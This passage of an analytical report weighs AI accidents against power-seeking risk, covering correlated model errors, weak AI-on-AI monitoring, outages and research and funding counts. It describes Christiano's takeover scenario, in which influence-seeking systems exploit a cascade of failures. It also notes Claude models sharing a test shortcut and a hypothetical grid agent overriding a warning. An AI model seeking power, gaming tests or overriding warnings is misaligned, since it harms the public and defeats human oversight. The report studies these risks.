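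The trap disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, because a perfect ranking would lead the firms to the two best candidates. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Both results concern the quality of ordinary decisions, so neither shows how bad a rare disaster could be. Incentives matter more for accidents. A hospital that buys the most accurate model gets the benefit, but others bear most of the added risk of a nationwide failure. If every hospital reasons this way, they may all buy the same model.

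### Do different models make different mistakes?

Companies could try to avoid the problem by using models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much variety this provides. They used published answers from two leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had picked the same wrong answer.

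When two models both got a question on Helm wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing would produce a match a third of the time, since each question has three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for these connections. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

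Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two students who had never met would choose many of the same ones. The 60% figure also measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it isn't an estimate of β.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. Part of this gap is justified, since good recruiters would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model underrates is much less likely to get a different verdict from another firm than if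 the firms judged independently.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. They started from an older measure called error consistency:

*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 91% of the time, *k* is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of the 1% expected with independent errors. A company that used one model to check the other would then miss 55% of the checked model's errors instead of 10%. As errors become rarer, this share gets closer to *k*, so *k* then plays much the same role as β.

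Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for the models' confidence and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used the measure to compare each model only with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This trend held for every subject in both sets of questions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

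In a test with nine models as judges, each judge also gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. An AI monitor may therefore be least able to spot errors in the systems most like it.

Both studies are limited because they tested models that are now old, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and models that share gaps in knowledge need not share a tendency to delete databases. Newer evidence from agents is narrower but closer to real accidents. In Anthropic's login test, every released Claude model took the same shortcut, so a customer using one Claude model to supervise another could not have counted on the supervisor to see anything wrong with it.

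### Christiano's cascade

Shared errors would matter most if failures in some systems made others more likely to fail. Christiano described such a sequence in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay about what could happen if people don't solve the problem of building AI that tries to do what they want. The essay has two scenarios. In one, AI systems gradually steer society towards goals that are easy to measure, such as reported crime, instead of what people care about. The other ends in a sudden breakdown, which develops in six steps:

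1. AI systems take over more and more work in companies, government and the armed forces. Some of them want influence, but they behave well because being useful is the best way to get it.
2. From time to time a system fails badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, for example. People fix these small failures, and may do it so well that they never get a medium-sized warning.
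3. Society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once.
4. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a local shock, and a few automated systems fail in response.
5. Their failures make the shock larger. Other systems now face conditions further from those of their training, so they fail too. People panic, which makes things worse.
6. When the breakdown is over, powerful systems that seek influence remain, and people can't get rid of them.

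Much of this could happen without any AI system seeking influence. Systems trained in normal conditions may fail in a crisis because they aren't robust, and each failure can make conditions less familiar for the other systems. Christiano notes that many things besides machine learning break in unfamiliar conditions. He also doubts that people could withstand such a cascade of failures without a large and expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines.

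But influence-seeking matters in two ways in Christiano's version. Once society can no longer recover, influence-seeking systems have less reason to cooperate, because they may gain more from the breakdown than from continuing to behave. They also make the loss permanent because they are still there afterwards, which Christiano calls the "key difference" from an ordinary accident. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that many readers would not realise the scenario could involve robot armies seizing control, and Christiano agreed that such armies were an important part of it.

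Another commenter questioned why the systems would turn on people, since the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. The commenter compared the danger to every world leader attempting a coup on the same day. The world might not recover from that, but this doesn't make it likely. A third reader replied that such failures don't need much coordination. In early twentieth-century China, many military commanders became warlords around the same time, as central authority collapsed.

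If no system seeks influence, Christiano's argument supports a weaker conclusion. A cascade of failures could still cause enormous damage, and some societies might take decades to rebuild. Survivors would face shortages and broken machines, but no opponent would be trying to stop them from recovering.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Ordinary software has already caused several large cascading failures. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had failed by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, banks and hospitals relied on many of them. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed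 operations.

Even a spare computer for every check-in desk didn't help an airline if the spares ran the same security software. In the beta-factor model, almost all of that day's failures had a shared cause. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of machines were running again.

CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once. If it had started with a few thousand machines, it would have seen them crash within minutes and stopped. Staged deployment, one of DeepMind's remedies for AI mistakes, would therefore probably have worked here. But staged deployment did not prevent either of the two largest outages of November 2026.

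### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed on 12 November and took almost 18 hours to recover. It has about 450 million users (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the cause was a hidden software defect in its gateway servers, which connect users to the service. The defect caused trouble only when three conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and the servers would have handled it without the defect.

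The safeguards then spread the problem. When a server stopped responding, an automatic system moved its traffic to working servers, which increased their load and exposed them to the same defect. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers eventually stopped responding. Within 14 minutes, half of the 32 worst-affected locations had lost more than half of their traffic.

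Users' devices made recovery harder by repeatedly trying to reconnect. They opened as many as 68% more connections than normal, so each server that came back faced a surge that could knock it out again. Researchers call this a metastable failure, an outage that sustains itself after its original cause is gone.

A day later, radar and radio connections became unreliable at 17 of the 22 US centres that direct high-altitude flights. The FAA, which certifies airliners and also runs US air traffic control, stopped takeoffs nationwide. Its head, Bryan Bedford, testified that the failure came from a single router in El Dorado, Arkansas (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install the router in October. On 13 November they went ahead with the installation although the router was still having trouble connecting,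 and it set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network and made both the main and backup lines unreliable.

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed two incompatible types of router. According to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, the company said that moving a circuit from copper wire to optical fibre had made the problem worse. Flights resumed less than five hours after the trouble began.

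In both cases, long experience had given false reassurance. L3Harris had carried out similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, and Microsoft blamed two bugs, the older of which had gone unnoticed for three months. Gradual release is good at finding faults that appear in a few machines under ordinary conditions, but it can easily miss a fault that appears only in a rare combination of conditions, or only when most of a network has changed.

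Other outages that month affected United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. It has found so many security flaws that organisations are rushing to repair their software, and hurried repairs can themselves cause failures. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage. This kind of shared pressure can weaken a set of safeguards even though it doesn't make systems fail at the same moment. If haste raises the failure rate of each of three independent safeguards from 1% to 2%, all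 three become eight times as likely to fail together.

### Why people recovered

These outages also support the case for putting power-seeking first. None came close to threatening humanity's survival. Engineers found and fixed the causes within hours or days, and nothing tried to stop them. Millions of automatic requests made Microsoft's servers hard to restart, but the requests didn't adapt when engineers intervened, whereas an AI system trying to stay in control might have.

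A shared flaw can make repair easier. Once CrowdStrike's engineers understood why one computer had crashed, they knew why the others had too. Investigating thousands of systems that had each failed for a different reason would take much longer. Similarly, a developer that corrects a flaw in an AI model can send the correction to every copy. But a model may be harder to correct than a faulty file, because removing a bad practice task changes only future training. Customers who need a working model in the meantime may have to return to an older one, which could have the same flaw.

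The air traffic failure was also manageable because aviation has a safe state, which is to keep aircraft on the ground. This is expensive and inconvenient, but it gives engineers time to fix the fault. Switching off an AI system that writes advertisements also harms no one. The argument that accidents are recoverable is therefore strong wherever people can stop using a system for long enough to repair it.

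### When repair comes too late

Some activities can't stop safely, and in others the damage is done before anyone can step in. Military warning systems are the clearest example. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

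The radar was a safeguard because it worked differently from the satellites and did not share their fault. If one AI model had interpreted the data from both, a single flaw could have produced two matching warnings, and an officer would have had a much stronger reason to believe them. Land-based nuclear missiles take about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so leaders might have only minutes to decide. If they launched in response to a false warning, people would die before engineers could find and repair even a simple flaw. The United States and China have said that humans will keep control of the decision to launch, but this gives limited protection if those humans depend on AI for information about what is happening.

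An electricity failure would do its harm more slowly. Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a total blackout operators have to begin with the few that can start on their own and reconnect the grid piece by piece. Suppose hospitals and water companies have three days of generator fuel. A one-day blackout would be an inconvenience for them, but in a ten-day blackout people may die in large numbers, even if the grid is fully repaired in the end. A company that has replaced its operators with AI could find that nobody on its staff knows how to restart the grid by hand, in which case switching off the faulty AI would be simple but wouldn't restore power.

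An accident can also release something that spreads by itself, as in the earlier example of an AI that creates a dangerous organism by mistake. Repairing the AI would not stop the organism. Such a release is probably the most direct route from an accident to human extinction, though a disease would still have to reach and kill people everywhere. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm could kill hundreds of millions of people, but whether it would kill everyone is much less certain. Even a power failure lasting months would be very unlikely to cause extinction.

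Someone who cares only about preventing extinction can therefore still worry more about power-seeking. But they also have a reason to prevent large accidents, because a cascade of failures could give a power-seeking system its best opportunity to take over. In Christiano's scenario, a moment of weakness allows influence-seeking systems to do this. A society that could keep its hospitals, power stations and army working without AI would be less likely to become that vulnerable, whether or not the first failure was an accident.

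A second AI model adds little of that protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A simple program that enforces one limit, or an operator who can telephone a power station, is much less likely to share a language model's mistakes. An electricity company could test its manual fallback by having staff run part of the grid without AI for a day in a season of low demand.

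## How much attention do reliability and accident prevention get?

People on both sides of the debate over whether AI safety neglects reliability can cite accurate counts, because they often count different groups. A topic that gets a lot of attention in one group can get almost none in another. Academic researchers publish a great deal on robustness. Product teams have to make their systems work, but outsiders see little of what they do. Safety teams at AI companies have their own priorities, as do the researchers and funders motivated by existential risk.

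### Academic research on robustness

Among peer-reviewed papers, robustness gets more attention than agents that escape human control. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential works. After reading through almost 2,800 candidates, they kept 383 papers and sorted them by the type of risk addressed.

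The largest of the eight groups covered problems with noise and outliers, such as a classifier failing because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest, called "undesirable behaviour", included work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and theoretical work on containing a superintelligence. Some research on misaligned goals was in a middle-sized group about control, so counting only the smallest group would underestimate interest in power-seeking.

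The method also favoured this result. "Robust" was a search term, while "deception" and "power" were not. The review left out most preprints and all forum posts, where researchers worried about existential risk publish much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions. Their search ended in November 2023, before companies gave AI agents much real work. A method for training an image classifier on badly labelled photographs is robustness research, but it does little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong database. The review therefore refutes the claim that hardly anyone works on reliability, but it doesn't show that researchers are working on the accidents that agents now cause.

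Lists of AI risks give reliability about as much prominence as conflicts between AI and human goals. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects published classifications of AI risk in a database at MIT. The March 2026 version covers 74 documents and 1,725 risks. Lack of capability or robustness appears in 56% of the documents and makes up 8% of the risks. AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones appears in 49% of the documents and makes up 7% of the risks.

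Slattery and colleagues also recorded what causes each risk and whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal. In 14% of the risks, an AI system causes unexpected harm after its release, which is close to this report's idea of an accident. In another 5%, an AI system causes expected harm after its release. This suggests that people who write lists of risks do consider accidents, but listing a risk takes much less effort than running a research programme on it.

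### Papers that drop out of the count

A much larger count comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis posted on LessWrong. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, except for the 2026 edition of one conference, which had not yet taken place. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract, and classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. That share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

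| Subfield of AI safety | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Control | 9 |
| Eight other subfields | 179 |

Reliability is missing from this table because the analysis puts it in a separate class, "truthfulness, reliability & XAI", which lies outside AI safety. (XAI, or explainable AI, tries to make a model's decisions understandable.) Its absence from the list of subfields doesn't mean that nobody at these conferences works on ordinary reliability.

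*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a different classification. It counts changes in a system's surroundings, estimates of uncertainty and safe exploration as safety research. All three are reliability topics, and two of them come from the accident agenda of 2016. Neither classification is wrong, but a claim of neglect that depends on choosing one of them is only about how research is labelled.

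The table doesn't show a field preoccupied with power-seeking either. Scheming, deception and control together account for 43 papers, fewer than 2% of the total. Adversarial robustness alone has almost seven times as many, and it was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022. Much of the work on interpretability and oversight could help people both guard against a power-seeking system and find ordinary errors. The conferences leave out a lot of relevant work, though, because research on control usually appears in reports, preprints and blog posts.

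A topic can also drop out of the count because it succeeds. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces how RLHF, the method of training models on human ratings, went from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 and stopped being a safety topic because it had become standard practice. Any reliability method that works well enough to sell will probably stop being counted as safety too. A small number of reliability papers labelled as safety could therefore mean that the subject is neglected, or that the rest of the industry has taken it over.

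### What companies publish and admit

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for neglected topics in 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and known harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors.

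Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies concentrate on testing and aligning models before release and severely neglect what happens afterwards.

Those percentages are probably too low, because the search terms were narrow. The terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could easily have missed a paper about misdiagnosed patients. Many of the topics, such as copyright and advertising, have little to do with reliability. Accuracy comes closest, and covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors. After adjustment for shared authorship, accuracy accounts for 24 of the companies' 1,527 papers and 28 of the universities' 3,578, which is about twice as large a share for the companies. Universities gave medicine the larger share, with 53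 papers to the companies' 9. This is roughly what one would expect if companies study the errors that customers of all kinds complain about and leave the dangers specific to hospitals to others.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, a focus on unlikely but catastrophic futures that treats the model itself as the source of danger. The charge of neglect includes this causal claim, but their counts can't establish it. A company that wanted to avoid lawsuits would publish little about the harm its products do, whatever its researchers believed about existential risk. The figure for universities is also nearly as low as the one for companies, although Strauss and colleagues reply that the same philosophy has spread to academic centres.

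We can learn even less about product teams from published papers, because an engineer who stops a shopping assistant from ordering the same item twice will rarely write a paper about it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, instead checked which AI risks companies in general admit to in public. They gathered 539 annual reports and other documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model picked out passages that acknowledged any of 24 risks, and people checked the results.

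Among the 100 largest companies, 18% acknowledged a lack of capability or robustness and 2% acknowledged misalignment. Judging by the figures for the next 900, only two of the 100 companies sampled from that group mentioned robustness and none mentioned misalignment. Across the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged no AI risk. Large companies thus acknowledge unreliability more often than misalignment, but most mention neither. Acknowledging a risk in an annual report is weak evidence that a company is working on it, and a company may manage a risk without reporting it. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the sample because neither was listed on a stock exchange when Saeri and colleagues drew it.

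Safety teams at AI companies do include people who work on robustness. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by the consultancy Arb Research, lists teams for robustness and "trustworthy AI" at OpenAI, alongside teams for alignment, interpretability and dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's list includes loss of control and resistance to jailbreaks, but its technical agenda does not cover harm from mistakes. Team names don't show how large the teams are. Anthropic's tests for destructive actions are better evidence, since they show a safety team putting considerable effort into harm that no agent intended.

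### What funders ask for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the most important philanthropic funder for this question. In the LessWrong analysis, 120 safety papers credited it, while 10 credited the next funder. Carlsmith wrote his report on power-seeking while on its staff. Its grants are a natural place to check whether a focus on power-seeking crowds out reliability.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from 2025, invited proposals in five clusters of topics and marked some as favourites. Its budget was roughly $40 million, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. In the first cluster, one team tries to make a system follow a specification of its safety behaviour "with very high reliability", while a second team looks for cases in which it fails. This uses the methods of reliability research, and a good result would also help prevent accidents,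 but the call is for reliable safety behaviour. For example, making a model refuse dangerous requests every time fits the call well, whereas a team would have to argue for including work on making an airline's agent issue the right refund every time.

The funder's interests are broader than the wording of that call, because it also helped pay for the Princeton group's reliability study. It has therefore supported both the best-known argument for putting power-seeking first and some of the best evidence that reliability needs separate attention. One grant doesn't reveal a funder's priorities, but it is evidence against the idea that people worried about existential risk refuse to fund reliability work. According to *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving's separate call on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was for projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Applicants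 proposing work on accidents would presumably have had to explain how those accidents could become catastrophic.

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out the 2026 priorities of a foundation that offers grants of up to $5 million. It starts by saying that nobody scientifically understands what makes AI systems trustworthy, a complaint that a reliability engineer could also make. The first of its three aims is to characterise and forecast misalignment. According to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, a notice to its researchers, this means finding out why models learn goals "that fail under distribution shift, pressure, or extended interaction".

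Schmidt Sciences' request for proposals includes distribution shift and agents' frequent failures during extended interaction under its first aim, which concerns misalignment. Distribution shift was also one of the five accident problems of 2016. A researcher who studies how an agent's errors build up over a long task could plausibly apply under this aim if the errors reveal something about the agent's goals. The second aim, better measurements and interventions, is open to reliability work without that condition. The third covers the oversight of superhuman systems and the risks of many AI systems interacting, according to Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*.

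In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute has funded both kinds of research. Its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with about £15 million, funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The earlier Systemic Safety Grants funded research on protecting the services and infrastructure in which people use AI, which is much closer to accident prevention.

Based on the wording of their calls for proposals, these funders mostly support reliability where it overlaps with misalignment, though the grants they make may differ. They have paid for work on robustness to attackers and unfamiliar conditions, but they rarely ask for work on everyday mistakes in its own right.

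### What company frameworks and laws cover

Companies' safety frameworks and new laws determine which dangers a developer has to assess before release and report afterwards. The power-grid agent from earlier in the report is a useful test of what they cover, in the version where it doesn't know that a line needs maintenance. Suppose its error causes a blackout that kills 60 people. Nobody misused the agent, and it never escaped human control.

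| Framework or law | Dangers it singles out | Does the blackout count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025 version) | Help with weapons of mass destruction; AI that automates AI research | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | No |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; automated AI research; AI that undermines human control | No |
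| California's SB 53 | Weapons; serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised AI; AI that evades control | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control | Possibly, as a further risk that the company identifies |

Companies revise their frameworks often, and Anthropic has since moved much of its assessment into separate risk reports. One of these covers the side effects of misaligned actions but excludes honest mistakes. OpenAI explains its choice of dangers most fully. It tracks only those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to put right. A blackout caused by an AI error could meet several of these conditions, but OpenAI would have to decide that it was a new kind of danger and could be measured in advance. As the Princeton group and Gleave have complained, good measures of this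 kind hardly exist, so a framework that covers only measurable dangers will keep leaving others out.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sixty deaths would meet that threshold, but the incident must also come about in one of the ways the law lists, and an unforeseen overload isn't one of them. The reckless version of the agent, which overrides a warning, is a harder case. The law covers unsupervised conduct that would be murder if a person had done it, and in California a person can commit murder by consciously disregarding a danger to life. It is debatable whether software can consciously disregard a danger.

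The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered autonomous conduct that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so it much more clearly included a reckless agent. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law.

European rules go further. The Code of Practice lists four dangers that every signatory must assess, and unreliability isn't among them. But signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, and the Code includes major accidents and unreliable performance among the things to consider. The AI Act, the law behind the Code, defines a serious incident to include a malfunction that leads to death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. That definition doesn't depend on the grid agent's knowledge or goals. The Act also sets accuracy and robustness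 requirements for high-risk uses. Once they apply, these requirements will matter more for ordinary accidents than the Code.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes mandatory incident reporting as concentrated in the EU, though California now also requires reports of some incidents. The paper adds that only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to any visible response.

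Some government writing about AI is broader in scope than the American laws. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents, most of them proposals from the US federal government. Lack of capability or robustness was among the five most commonly covered risks, along with security, privacy, transparency and failures of governance. The ratings are rough, because the model tended to count a risk as covered wherever a document used the language of governance. Even so, lawmakers seem to mention reliability often when they write about AI in general but omit it when they write about the most capable models.

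The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the most capable general-purpose systems by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, lists reliability alongside loss of control as one of two kinds of malfunction. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the previous edition, warns against focusing too much on reliability, since it is related to safety but isn't the same thing.

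### Is this a sensible division of labour?

Someone who puts power-seeking first can accept all these figures and think the gap is what good planning would produce. On this view, companies will pay for reliability themselves because they lose customers when their products fail, but they lose hardly any today over the risk that a future system might seek power. A charity with $40 million should therefore spend it on power-seeking, and a law about catastrophe should leave refunds to the market.

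Some evidence supports this explanation. Companies gave accuracy a larger share of their papers than universities did. RLHF moved out of the safety field once it proved useful in products. METR's time horizons show that newer agents are much more reliable on tasks of a given length, and this happened without legislation. The funding figures also support the explanation. Coefficient Giving's 120 papers are about 5% of the safety papers in the LessWrong analysis, and safety papers are only 4.2% of the total. Even if Coefficient Giving funded only research on power-seeking, many other people could still study reliability.

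But an incentive to do the work doesn't guarantee that it gets done. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judged in March that AI was still far from the standards of reliability and security that high-stakes uses require, after years in which companies had strong commercial reasons to improve. The Princeton group found only modest gains in consistency. The problem may simply be hard. Or customers may tolerate unreliable agents as long as they are cheap and quick, in which case companies will stop improving them well before they are reliable enough to use in a power station.

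The explanation also doesn't establish everything its supporters need it to. A company profits from improving its own product's reliability only when customers can see the improvement, and only until further improvement costs more than it earns. It doesn't profit from preventing accidents that are rare, very large or shared between many companies, which are the accidents most likely to be catastrophic.

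### Where the commercial incentive stops

Customers can't pay for protection against rare failures if they can't compare products. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks, a tester needs about three million tasks in a row without a failure. A firm that gives its agent 1,000 tasks a month would need 250 years to run that many. The developer could collect the same amount of data in a month from 3,000 such customers. But it has little reason to publish what it learns, since an honest failure rate would look bad if competitors published none. Strauss and colleagues make the same point about research in general, arguing that the companies with the fullest data on AI in use have the least incentive to study its harms in public.

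A company can't lose more than it is worth, which weakens its incentive to prevent very large accidents, as in the earlier example of the $200 million firm and the $10 billion disaster. Compulsory insurance could restore some of that incentive, but insurers also need failure rates to set a price.

Shared failures weaken the incentive in another way. Suppose ten companies use the same model, and one of them has a near miss that would cost $200,000 to investigate. The findings would save each company an expected $50,000, or $500,000 in total. But a company that paid for the investigation alone would end up $150,000 worse off, so none would investigate if each considered only its own interests.

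The figures on multi-agent risk suggest that the division of labour is not working well and that no group is covering the failures companies have little reason to prevent. In the MIT classification, multi-agent risk is harm from interactions between AI systems, including failures that cascade from one system to the next.

| | Lack of capability or robustness | Misalignment | Multi-agent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
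| Share of 74 published risk lists that include it | 56% | 49% | 7% |
| Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it | 18% | 2% | 1% |

Multi-agent risk was also among the risks that the fewest governance documents covered, and 45 of the 2,328 safety papers were about it. These counts are imperfect, because three of them use the same classification and the category includes deliberate collusion between AI systems as well as accidents. The category is also newer than the others, so some of the gap may close as people give more work to groups of agents. Schmidt Sciences has begun to ask for proposals. But academics, large companies and lawmakers all give multi-agent risk little attention, which isn't true of robustness in general.

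Near misses get even less attention. The public AI Incident Database lists 253 incidents under lack of capability or robustness, but it depends heavily on news reports, which seldom cover near misses. Airlines were also reluctant to publicise their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which can't fine them or take away their licences. A similar service for AI would need to be run by an organisation that doesn't sell models or punish the people who use them, and developers would have to let their customers' engineers report to it.
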